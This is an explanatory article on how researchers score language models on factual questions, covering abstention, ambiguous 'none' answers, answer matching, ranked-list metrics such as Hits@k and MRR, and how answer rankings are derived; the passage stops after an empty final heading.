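# Scoring language models on factual questions: ranked lists of answers, "none" and "I don't know"

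## What is measured when a language model answers a factual question?

Researchers use a factual benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, to measure how many a language model gets right. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the program's parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts its training text well, and the parameters come to store many facts along with grammar and style. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) calls these facts parametric knowledge, to distinguish them from facts a system looks up in an outside source while it answers.

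Factual recall is answering a question from parametric knowledge alone, without a search engine or documents. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models without tools on 1,000 questions about obscure facts, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly. With tools, performance was nearly perfect, so if the evaluator allows search on questions like these, the score mostly measures the search.

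### From question to grade

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,104 questions for models without search. One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The gold answer is Tommy Morgan. A gold answer is the answer (or set of answers) that the benchmark counts as correct, whatever else may be true.

The evaluator sends the question to the model and receives a reply, which may be two words or two paragraphs. A grader, which can be a person, a short program or another language model, then judges the reply against the gold answer. Here the grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives the question, the gold answer and the reply, and returns a label. Because the label can vary between runs, Cheng and colleagues draw three for every reply and average them.

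"Tommy Morgan" is correct, and any other player's name is incorrect. "I don't know" is an abstention, a reply that gives no answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the label "not attempted" for such replies, along with the benchmark SimpleQA. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats it as a spectrum. In the middle are replies that decline to answer and then guess anyway, which the grader also has to classify.

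Three measures come out of the labels. Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of all questions, including those the model declined. Coverage is the share of questions the model answered. Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of correct replies divided by the number of questions answered. One equation ties them together:

accuracy = coverage × accuracy on attempted questions

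Two OpenAI models from 2025 show why a single figure is not enough. On the benchmark with the harmonica question, o3 looks slightly better than GPT-5, with an accuracy of 57.0% against 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. (In the equation, GPT-5's accuracy is 0.867 × 64.3% = 55.7%.) Per hundred questions, o3 gives about one more right answer than GPT-5 and about ten more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which accuracy doesn't take into account.

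### What "none" can mean

Most benchmark questions have exactly one answer because the people who built the benchmark removed questions with no answer or several. Without that filter, "none" becomes a possible reply, and its meaning is ambiguous.

An answer of "none" can mean that no answer exists. AKBC (2026), a yearly competition in building databases from language models, asks a model to list from memory every country that shares a land border with a given one. Mauritius is an island, so the gold answer is the empty set, and "none" is a true statement about geography. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) uses a more absurd example, the capital of Albert Einstein. In reading tests, "none" can mean only that the supplied passage doesn't contain an answer. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes the roughly 50,000 unanswerable questions of this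 kind in SQuAD 2.0, which may well have answers elsewhere.

An empty set of answers can also mean that the model does not know. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) describes a prompt in which one worked example pairs the birthplace of Ferydoon Zandi with the reply "Don't know", because the model had got that question wrong. Zandi has a birthplace, but the protocol turns "Don't know" into an empty set of answers, the same result as a correct reply about Mauritius. The reply also does not prove that the fact is missing from the model's parameters. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that the correct answer was often among the model's high-probability candidates even when the model replied "unsure".

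Finally, "none" can mean that the model has no further candidates. Suppose the evaluator asks for three neighbours of the Dominican Republic, most likely first. The country borders only Haiti, so a model that writes "Haiti, none, none" has answered the question, and the first "none" just marks the end of the list.

Gold answers can be just as ambiguous. AKBC also asks in which city a person died, and its rules make the answer empty if the person is alive or if no city is known. A living person has no city of death, but if someone died in an unrecorded place, an answer exists that the database lacks, and a model that named the right city would be marked wrong. Wikidata has separate markers for the two situations, "novalue" and "somevalue", but the competition's format drops the distinction. Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025) report in *LM-KBC 2025* that three of the six relations in the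 previous edition allowed empty answers.

One medical multiple-choice test lets models keep these meanings apart by offering "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as separate options. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that a model called Jev chose "None of the above" on 53.9% of the questions where it was the right choice, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 10.5% of the questions where that was right. A hundred of the questions concerned an organ that does not exist. Jev picked a real-looking answer for 52 of them, "None of the above" for 38 and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 10. Only the last 10 earned credit, which seems harsh on the 38 "None of the above" answers, since none of the options about a fictional organ is true. Even GPT-6 Sol, which scored 94.6% on the answerable questions, chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 8.6% of the questions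 that called for it.

### Comparing the reply with the gold answer

The simplest grader is exact matching, which accepts a reply only if it matches the gold answer character for character. It is free and repeatable, and it hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects correct ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers that two models gave to questions from three older benchmarks. The judges found 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the gold answer rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

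Exact matching can miss a much larger share of correct answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) sorts candidate answers to questions about people's spouses. Of these, 669 matched the gold answer exactly. A model grader accepted another 2,887, and a hand check of 135 of those found 129 correct. If that rate holds for the rest, exact matching catches about one correct answer in five.

Matching against aliases fixes part of this. The gold answer becomes a list of accepted names, and the program standardizes the format of the reply and the names before comparing them. AKBC converts replies to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and then looks for a match with the official label or any known alias. It accepts numbers that are off by up to 5%. A correct reply is still marked wrong if the list doesn't include its wording. For example, the grading instructions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026)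 treat "17th Amendment, U.S." and "Amendment XVII" as correct for the same gold answer, so an alias list would have to include both.

A language model used as a grader needs no such list, because it can recognise a paraphrase. Such graders are usually checked against human annotators, and they agree closely. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of replies, depending on the type of question. In *ListQA* (2026), agreement was 92.8% over 3,313 items from lists. But the humans in both comparisons followed the same grading criteria as the model, so this agreement shows only that the grader applies its instructions properly. The gold answer could still be incomplete.

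Feng and colleagues tested completeness by having annotators check the facts, and collected 26 answers that the annotators found right but a benchmark's labels marked wrong. Model graders that saw only the list of accepted answers gave these an average score of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78. On a later, larger sample, exact matching credited about 18% of the correct answers, the containment rule about 72%, and a yes-or-no model grader about 80%.

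### "Marble" and "Tuckahoe marble"

El Hamdani and colleagues keep the strict grader and instead force the model to use the gold answer's wording. In their example, a model is asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made from and replies that it is made from marble. The gold answer is "Tuckahoe marble", so exact matching gives the reply no credit.

In their method, retrieval-constrained decoding, a program collects the possible answers to each question from a database, for instance everything the database lists as a material of some object. It arranges the answers' official names in a tree, token by token. While the model writes, it can choose only tokens that continue a name in the tree, or a separator that starts another name. The model's parameters don't change. Under this constraint the model answers "Tuckahoe marble".

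Many of the questions have several right answers, so the score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the given names that are right) and recall (the share of the right names that the model gave). On 19,137 questions about entities with Wikipedia pages, the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, rose from 32.3% without the constraint to 46.0% with it. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.0% with the constraint, slightly above the larger model without it. The constraint changes how the evaluator collects answers, and it affected the score about as much as a ninefold difference in model size.

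Only part of that gain is knowledge that strict matching had hidden. The candidate list fixes the spelling, but it also removes most of the wrong answers. When El Hamdani and colleagues replaced the short list for each question with one tree of 3.6 million names, the large model's score fell back to 35.8%. Of its gain, 3.5 points therefore came from the constraint on wording and 10.2 from the narrower choice. For the small model, the figures were 8.3 and 3.9. The constraint can also change the answer itself, not just its spelling. In one of their examples, which asked for the language of an Indian television series, the unconstrained model replied "Punjabi" and the constrained model replied "Hindi". The claim that strict matching understates knowledge still holds, since scores rose even with the full tree, but the large model's 46.0% with the short list is closer to a multiple-choice result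 than to free recall.

It is also unclear whether "marble" should count as correct, since it is true but less specific than the gold answer. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, study the same situation with dates and places. Their accuracy measure counts a bare year as correct when the gold answer is a full date. A second measure scores the year by how far it narrows down the date within a thousand-year span. By their formula, a correct year earns about 0.54, the exact day 1, an abstention 0 and any wrong answer −1. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) has no such intermediate score. Its instructions are to mark incomplete answers "incorrect" and answers too vague to make a factual claim "not attempted", and it is left to decide which of the two applies.

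### The choices in every protocol

Before asking any questions, the evaluator must decide how many answers to request. The harmonica question calls for one name, while AKBC calls for the complete set. The evaluator can also request a ranked list, which gives several candidates for one question with the most likely first. An evaluator who requests one answer needs a rule for replies that offer several. Haas and colleagues instruct their grader to treat such a reply as not attempted unless it gives one candidate as its final answer.

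A model may also decline to answer. A benchmark can forbid this, permit it or reward it. Permitting it without rewarding it does little to encourage it, since, as Cheng and colleagues note, guessing is the best strategy when accuracy is the measure.

Whether a model is warned that some questions may have no answer matters separately from whether it is allowed to decline. *Jev in Medicine* cites earlier results for GPT-4o on the medical test with the fictional organ. GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt, and between 44.4% and 51.8% with prompts that included the warning.

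The score also depends on how the protocol counts each reply. An "I don't know" lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, but it is excluded from accuracy on attempted questions. If the protocol converts "I don't know" into an empty list, a model that gives this reply when asked which countries share a land border with Mauritius is marked correct, because Mauritius has no land borders.

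## How is a ranked list of answers turned into a score?

Suppose a question asks which city a little-known composer died in. A language model gives Vienna a probability of 0.55, Prague 0.20, Graz 0.10, Brno 0.05, Linz 0.02, and all other cities combined 0.08. Assume that only one city is correct and that the probabilities are accurate, so over many questions like this one the first candidate is right 55% of the time. The model lists the five named cities in that order, and the evaluator has to turn the list into a score.

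### Hits@k and reciprocal rank

Hits@k is the share of questions with a correct answer among the first k candidates. For a single question it is either 1 or 0. If the composer died in Graz, the list scores 0 on Hits@1, but 1 on Hits@3 and Hits@5. The expected score is the sum of the first k probabilities, which is 0.55 for Hits@1, 0.85 for Hits@3 and 0.92 for Hits@5. Hits@1 is the same as accuracy when the first candidate counts as the model's answer. Order within the first k makes no difference, so reversing the list of five cities would leave the expected Hits@5 at 0.92.

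Reciprocal rank does depend on the order. It is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, or 0 if the list contains none. Vienna would earn 1, Prague 1/2, Graz 1/3, Brno 1/4 and Linz 1/5. Before the evaluator looks up the gold answer, the expected reciprocal rank of the list is

0.55 × 1 + 0.20 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 1/4 + 0.02 × 1/5 ≈ 0.70

In reverse order it would be only 0.24. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all N questions:

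MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

The idea comes from research on search engines. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023) traces it to Cooper, who in 1968 considered people who want exactly one relevant item and proposed measuring the position of the first such item in the results. Kantor and Voorhees later proposed using the reciprocal of that position.

The credit for a correct answer falls by half a point between first and second place, but by only a twentieth of a point between fourth and fifth. Correct answers ranked first therefore supply most of the score (0.55 of the 0.70 in the example), and *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that Hits@1 and MRR are often closely related for this reason.

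### The best list under these rules

Listing the candidates from most to least probable gives the highest expected reciprocal rank. To see why, take any list in which a less likely candidate stands above a more likely one. Let the upper position be i and the lower one j, and let the candidates there have probabilities p and q, with q greater than p. Swapping the two changes the expected score by

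(q − p) × (1/i − 1/j)

Both factors are positive, so the swap always raises the expected score, and it can be repeated until the list is in order of probability. Putting Prague above Vienna, for instance, would lower the expected score by 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Under Hits@k, the model only has to put the k most likely candidates in the first k slots, in any order.

By the same arithmetic, adding a guess to the end of the list never lowers the expected score. A candidate with probability p in position j raises the expected reciprocal rank by p/j and, if j is no greater than k, the expected Hits@k by p. Linz adds 0.004 to the first and 0.02 to the second. A wrong guess at the end subtracts nothing, because the earlier candidates keep their positions. A model that maximises its expected score therefore fills every slot, even if the last city has a one in a thousand chance of being correct.

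This affects comparisons between models. A second model with the same probabilities might stop after Vienna because it gives no other candidate a high probability, and its expected Hits@5 would then be 0.55 instead of 0.92. The four wrong cities in the longer list may also mislead a reader, and neither metric accounts for that.

### From five answers to one at TREC

In 1999, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question answering track to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), its series of workshops for comparing search systems. The systems in this track searched a collection of news articles instead of answering from memory, but they also returned ranked lists of answers, so NIST had to decide how to turn each list into a score.

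In the first round, according to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, a system returned up to five responses, best first, to each of 200 factual questions. Each response consisted of a document identifier and a text snippet of at most 50 or 250 bytes. Human assessors read the snippets, and NIST scored the systems by MRR. NIST's outline for 2000 has the same format, with 693 questions. NIST's *Question Answering Collections* explains that each score had two versions from that year on. The strict version counted a correct snippet as wrong if the document did not support it, and the lenient version counted it as correct.

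NIST's *Reciprocal Rank* lists several drawbacks of the metric. A question can receive only six different scores (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0). A system gets no credit for finding more than one correct answer or for "knowing it doesn't know".

In 2002 TREC began requiring systems to return exactly one response per question, and the response had to be the answer itself instead of a snippet containing it. Voorhees gives the reasons for both changes in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003).

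The case for exact answers rests on examples like a question asking which US river is called the Big Muddy. In 2001 assessors accepted "the Mississippi", but also a string of fragments that named the Mississippi next to Minnesota and the Gulf of Mexico. A system could earn full credit with such a string without working out which of the names was the answer. Voorhees considered the ability to find exactly where an answer begins and ends crucial to further progress.

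The other change was meant to test whether a system could recognise that it had found a correct answer. Voorhees writes that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know". A system allowed five guesses had little need to judge whether it had found a correct answer. Now it had to choose a single response to each question. It also had to rank its responses to all 500 questions by confidence, and that order affected the official score.

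The comparison between systems was slightly less stable when they gave one exact answer per question instead of five snippets. Assessors disagree about some answers, so Voorhees tested whether the order of the systems depended on whose judgments NIST used. The test used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With five snippets, the average correlation with the final ranking was 0.956 in 1999 and 0.967 in 2001. With one exact answer in 2002, it was 0.945 when systems were ranked by the number of correct answers alone.

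Voorhees expected a decrease, since one response contains less information than five, and regards any value above 0.9 as acceptable. The assessors now also had to judge exactness, which may also have contributed to the decrease. They disagreed on about half of the 3,725 responses that at least one of the three assessors put in a category other than "wrong". For example, when the question was who Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others marked it inexact.

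### The five-answer format today

BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, still uses the older format. BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines*, for the 2026 edition, ask for up to five names per factual question, ordered by decreasing confidence. The official measure is MRR. BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications* also define a "strict accuracy", which is Hits@1, and a "lenient accuracy", which is Hits@5. (These have nothing to do with the strict and lenient scores at TREC.)

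The competing systems are now mostly language models combined with search. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) mentions versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude among them. In the preliminary results, the best MRR in each of the four batches of questions was between 0.400 and 0.588 when the systems received documents selected by experts. These numbers are rough, because each batch has only 11 to 23 questions of this type. In the last batch, the top score was 0.576 with the experts' documents and 0.409 without them, but with 11 questions this difference amounts to less than two correct answers in first place.

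The choice of metric can decide which system scores higher. In the first batch of BioASQ's *Task 11b*, from 2023, the system IISR-1 beat another, OWLMan, on Hits@1 (0.4211 to 0.3684) but lost to it on Hits@5 (0.4211 to 0.5789) and MRR (0.4211 to 0.4649). These figures fit a batch of 19 questions on which IISR-1 got eight right in first place and none lower down, while OWLMan got seven right in first place and four lower down.

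Two submissions from one team in BioASQ's *Task 13b*, from 2025, have the same MRR, 0.3846, but ranked their correct answers differently. If the batch had 26 questions, which fits all the figures, one submission had ten correct answers in first place, and the other had nine in first place and two in second. MRR counts two second places the same as one first place. This weighting is a convention, and someone who reads only the first answer would prefer the submission with ten correct answers in first place.

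### Questions with several correct answers

All the metrics so far depend only on where the first correct answer appears, which is a problem when the question asks for a set. The BioASQ guidelines illustrate the answer format with a gold answer of three diseases: pneumonia, influenza (also accepted as "grippe") and bronchitis. If one model replies "pneumonia, asthma, grippe" and another "pneumonia, asthma, malaria", both have a reciprocal rank of 1, although the first found two of the diseases and the second found one.

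Precision (the share of the given names that are right) and recall (the share of the right names given) separate the two replies. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first reply scores 2/3 on precision, recall and F1, and the second scores 1/3 on all three. These measures ignore the order of the names, so putting a model's surest answer first doesn't raise its score.

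Recall can also reflect rank if the evaluator counts only the first N candidates. *ReQA* (Ahmad, Constant and colleagues, 2019) uses this measure alongside MRR to score models that rank about 92,000 sentences by how well they answer a question. Recall at N equals Hits@N when a question has one gold answer, but it can be lower when there are several. For example, the question "How tall is Mount Olympus?" appears twice in the data, once about Greece and once about Cyprus, and the benchmark accepts both answers. A model that ranks the Greek answer first has a Hits@1 of 1 but a recall at 1 of 0.5, which is the highest possible for this question because only one candidate is counted.

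A wrong guess also lowers the score by reducing precision. The composer died in only one city, so a reply of n cities that includes the right one has a precision of 1/n, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/(n + 1). The table gives the expected scores for the model from the start of the section, depending on where it stops listing cities.

| Cities listed | Expected Hits@5 | Expected reciprocal rank | Expected F1 |
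|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| + Prague | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| + Graz | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| + Brno | 0.90 | 0.696 | 0.36 |
| + Linz | 0.92 | 0.700 | 0.31 |

Under F1, the model should stop after Vienna. Adding a second city would raise the expected score only if its probability were more than half of the first city's, and Prague's 0.20 is less than half of Vienna's 0.55. The same model should therefore list five cities under one rule and one under another, so the evaluator has to tell the model which rule applies.

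When several answers can be correct, sorting by probability is also no longer always best. Suppose a question asks for an author of a certain article, and the model assigns probability 0.5 to the article being one by Adams and Baker and 0.4 to it being one by Clark. Adams and Baker each have a probability of 0.5, so a list in order of probability is "Adams, Baker, Clark", with an expected reciprocal rank of 0.5 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.63. But Baker is right only when Adams is too, so putting Baker second adds nothing to the score. "Adams, Clark, Baker" scores 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70.

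Researchers who work with knowledge graphs score one correct answer at a time and usually remove the other known correct answers from the ranking. A knowledge graph is a database of three-part facts, such as "France, shares a border with, Spain". The evaluator hides one part, here Spain, and the model ranks all entities in the database as candidates for the gap. If it ranks Germany first, Belgium second and Spain third, Spain's raw rank is 3, even though Germany and Belgium are also correct. *HERGC* (2025) follows the usual practice and reports "filtered" scores, for which the evaluator removes Germany and Belgium because the database already contains them as answers, and Spain moves up to first place.

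Filtering makes the score fairer, but it can only remove answers that are in the database, so a true answer missing from it still counts against the model. Each hidden fact is also a separate query, so a country with eight neighbours can enter the average eight times, whereas at TREC every question counted once.

### Details the protocol has to fix

**Duplicates and aliases.** The model might list "Vienna" first and "Wien", the German name, second. If the evaluator scores the list as it is, Prague drops to third place, Linz drops out, and the expected reciprocal rank falls from 0.70 to 0.65. If the evaluator merges the two names before scoring, the expected reciprocal rank is still almost 0.70. Expected Hits@5 is 0.90 either way.

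With a strict grader, however, a duplicate can help. If the gold answer accepts only one of the two spellings and the model can't tell which, listing both ensures a match. Since its fifth edition, BioASQ has told participants not to submit synonyms. In return, its experts inspect the submitted answers and add correct names that the gold answer lacked. For questions that ask for a set, BioASQ counts an entity once, however many of its names appear in the reply, so that a model can't raise its precision by repeating the answer it is most confident in.

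If a model gives more than k candidates, the evaluator can cut the list after position k. Without a cut, a correct answer in sixth place would earn 1/6, and because extra guesses carry no penalty, the model would do best to keep listing candidates indefinitely. BioASQ caps the list at 100 entries even for questions that ask for a set, where extra names already lower the precision.

A list that is too short needs no special treatment under Hits@k or MRR, since an empty slot scores the same as a wrong answer. An empty list must still count as 0 in the average, or a model could raise its MRR by skipping hard questions. For precision, the evaluator must choose whether to divide the number of correct answers by the number given or the number requested. If a model is asked for five answers and gives only "Vienna", which is correct, its precision is 1 by the first method and 0.2 by the second.

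**Several answers in one slot.** A model might write "Vienna, Prague, Graz, Brno or Linz" in the first slot. If the grader accepts any entry that contains the gold answer, expected Hits@1 rises from 0.55 to 0.92 and the ranking becomes meaningless. TREC's snippets had this weakness. BioASQ's submission format has a separate inner list for each slot, and only the first name in it counts. Haas and colleagues' rule for single answers treats such a reply as not attempted unless it settles on one candidate, and the same rule could be applied to each slot.

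**Ties.** Instead of asking for an ordered list, some evaluators have the model score each candidate and then sort by score. *Don't Forget to Connect! Improving RAG with Graph-based Reranking* (2024) notes that ties are common when language models generate such scores. Suppose the model gives all five cities the same score and Vienna is correct. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the evaluator places Vienna at the top of the tied group and 0.2 if it places Vienna at the bottom. Giving Vienna the average position, third, yields 0.33, and a random position yields 0.46 on average.

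*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* lists these four policies and a fifth, which keeps the order in which the program received the candidates. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) recommends the random position. Placing the correct answer at the top of a tie gives a perfect score to a model that cannot tell any of the candidates apart, while placing it at the bottom penalises every tie as heavily as possible. The choice mattered in practice, since the 2019 paper attributes the unusual results of some neural network methods to unsuitable evaluation protocols.

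## Where does a language model's ranking of answers come from?

The composer example took the model's probabilities for five cities as given. But a language model computes probabilities only for the next token, so an evaluator who wants a ranking of whole answers has to construct one. The four common ways to do this can rank the same model's answers differently.

| Source of the ranking | What the evaluator does | What the order reflects |
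|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Reads off the likeliest tokens at the point where the answer begins | Which word, or piece of a word, could come next |
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers | How often the model gives each answer |
| Requested guesses | Asks once for k answers, the likeliest first | What the model writes when a prompt calls for a list |
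| Scores for given candidates | Supplies the answers and derives a score for each from the model | Whether the model can recognise a correct answer |

### Next-token probabilities

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues ranked answers by token probability in an early test of factual recall called LAMA. They turned database facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had each model rank about 21,000 tokens as possible fillers. They used only facts whose answer is a single token, so ranking the tokens also ranked the answers.

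The strongest model was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, it ranked the correct answer first in 32.3% of cases, averaged over 41 relations. BERT ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens in about 60% of cases and among its top hundred in 80%.

A model can rank the correct answer high by knowing only what kind of answer fits. Asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence a probability of about 17% each, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but all five are Italian cities, and his Italian name is enough to suggest them. Petroni and colleagues therefore included a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always ranks the most frequent answers for that relation first. It scored 22.0%, only about ten points less than BERT-large. On one-to-one relations such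 as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%. On relations where both sides can have several partners, BERT-large scored only 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%.

In December 2024, Tao and colleagues applied the same idea to nine newer models that answer in free text. The questions came from DBpedia (a database extracted from Wikipedia), the film database IMDB and the book site Goodreads, and each set separated popular, less popular and rare entities. The prompt told the model to answer "unsure" if it didn't know, and included an example question about the capital of an invented country. For each question, the researchers checked whether the correct answer appeared among the k most likely tokens. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Washington state is Seattle but also gives the correct answer, "Olympia", a high probability.

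The paper reports that Meta's LLaMA3-8B had a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9% on DBpedia, and concludes that models store many more facts than their answers reveal. The appendix gives lower Hits@5 figures for the same model: 48.3% for popular entities, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for rare ones. All three are below 57.9%, so no average of them could equal it, but even the lowest is more than twice the Hits@1 of 17.2%.

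### Three shared letters

The matching rule is a bigger problem for this conclusion. Most answers are longer than one token, so Tao and colleagues count a match if any of the top k tokens shares at least three consecutive characters with the gold answer. This gives credit to a model that starts writing "Olympia" with the token "Oly", but "lymph" and "piano" also match "Olympia". The rule as they describe it makes no exception for common words, so "the" and "and" both match "Netherlands". The token "uns", the beginning of "unsure", also matches "New Brunswick".

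Such accidents become more likely as k grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrelated token matches the gold answer 2% of the time and that tokens match independently. The chance of at least one match among k tokens is then

1 − 0.98^k

This is 10% for k = 5, 64% for k = 50 and 87% for k = 100. Accidents of spelling therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase at k = 5, but they could explain most of the score at k = 100.

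The results show signs of accidental matches. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, answered only 0.6% of the questions about rare DBpedia entities correctly, yet its Hits@100 on them was 70.8%. On popular entities, its accuracy doubled to 1.2%, but its Hits@100 was only slightly higher, at 75.3%. Tao and colleagues interpret this pattern as knowledge that the model has but fails to express, especially about obscure subjects. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, because they don't depend on how well known the subject is.

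The rule looks lenient even at k = 1. LLaMA3-8B answered between 5.1% and 9.8% of the DBpedia questions correctly, depending on popularity, but its Hits@1 was 17.2%. The researchers always had the model choose its most likely token, so the token that matches at k = 1 is also the first token of the model's actual answer. Unless they graded full answers more strictly than tokens in some other way, many of these matches came from wrong answers.

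A simple control would be to compare the top tokens for each question with the gold answer to a different question. If the question is about a person's birthplace and the borrowed answer is a record label, the match rate measures how often spelling alone produces a match. If the borrowed answer is another person's birthplace, the rate also includes matches the model gets from knowing that the answer is a city. Only matches above this rate are evidence that the model knows something about the person. Tao and colleagues instead defend the metric by pointing out that the gap appears in every domain and that Hits@k ranks the models in a different order from accuracy, but accidental matches could cause both.

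The experiment with "unsure" is better evidence, because the model writes out a full answer. A program takes the most likely tokens and removes those that begin with "uns", have fewer than three characters or are common function words. It then adds the most likely remaining token to the prompt and lets the model continue. With this filter, the accuracy of LLaMA3-70B rose from 11.2% to 23.0% on popular DBpedia entities and from 6.0% to 12.7% on rare ones. The effect varied a lot between models. Mistral-7B, for example, improved only from 16.5% to 16.7% on the popular entities.

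So at least some models reply "unsure" to questions they could have answered correctly. But the figures count only the correct answers that the filter uncovers, not the wrong ones, and some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. Tao and colleagues describe the filter as a tool for analysis, not as a way to run a model in practice.

### Repeated sampling

Sampling produces whole answers, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how a token would have continued. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. At 0, it always takes the most likely token, so there is no point in repeating the run.

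In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten replies to each question from the model being tested and used a language model to group replies with the same meaning. They took the most frequent answer as the tested model's answer, and that answer's share of the ten replies as the model's confidence. Drawing twenty replies from ChatGPT did not make the confidence noticeably more accurate.

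Ten replies are enough to find the most probable answer, but not to rank the rest. In the composer example, Vienna would appear five or six times on average. Brno, with a probability of 0.05, has only a 40% chance of appearing, and Linz, with 0.02, has an 18% chance. The evaluator would need about 150 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing Linz at least once. Cities that appear once each are also tied.

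The sampling settings can also shorten the list. Tian and colleagues used each commercial model's default settings, and Claude's default limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If each city in the example were a single token, a model with this setting would answer only Vienna or Prague, however many times the evaluator asked.

### Asking for several guesses

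Asking the model for the list directly takes the least compute. Tian and colleagues' prompt for this begins "Provide your k best guesses and the probability that each is correct", with a number in place of k. The model is to follow a fixed format, giving each guess as briefly as possible, then a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, with no explanation. The evaluator takes the guess with the highest stated probability as the model's answer.

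They tested whether the stated probabilities matched how often the answers were correct, using 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Their main measure was calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated probability and compared the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were correct. The error is 0 if a model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 0.7, and likewise at every other level. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

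| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, two guesses | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The stated probabilities were more realistic than the sampling frequencies on all three sets. Asking for four guesses instead of one also helped a lot on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues took this idea from a finding in psychology that people are less overconfident after they consider alternatives.

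A lower calibration error doesn't mean that the model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The study also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all levels of coverage. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.843 on SciQ with one guess and 0.815 with four. Asking for four guesses brought the stated probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but made them slightly less useful for deciding which answers to trust. The study evaluates only the top guess, so it doesn't test whether the second guess is right more often than the third, which an evaluator who uses the whole list needs to know.

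In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) then compared this prompt with others. When they asked for one answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually multiples of five. On a set of school mathematics problems, far fewer than 80% of these answers were correct. Of the alternative prompts they tried on GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses reduced the overconfidence most.

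They also used the agreement among five sampled replies as a measure of confidence, which had a lower calibration error on average than the several-guesses prompt (0.187 against 0.246). Agreement was much better on the mathematics problems (0.063 against 0.398) and on questions about dates (0.170 against 0.401), but the several-guesses prompt was better on professional law (0.167 against 0.260), business ethics (0.124 against 0.207) and a set of commonsense questions (0.140 against 0.233). One likely reason is that the sampled replies included step-by-step reasoning. Tian and colleagues rule this out in their prompt, and a model can hardly solve a mathematics problem without it. A prompt for several guesses may therefore be no worse than sampling for questions that depend more on memory than on calculation. However, none of the five sets is a plain test of factual recall, and both studies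 used models from 2023 or earlier.

### Scoring given candidates

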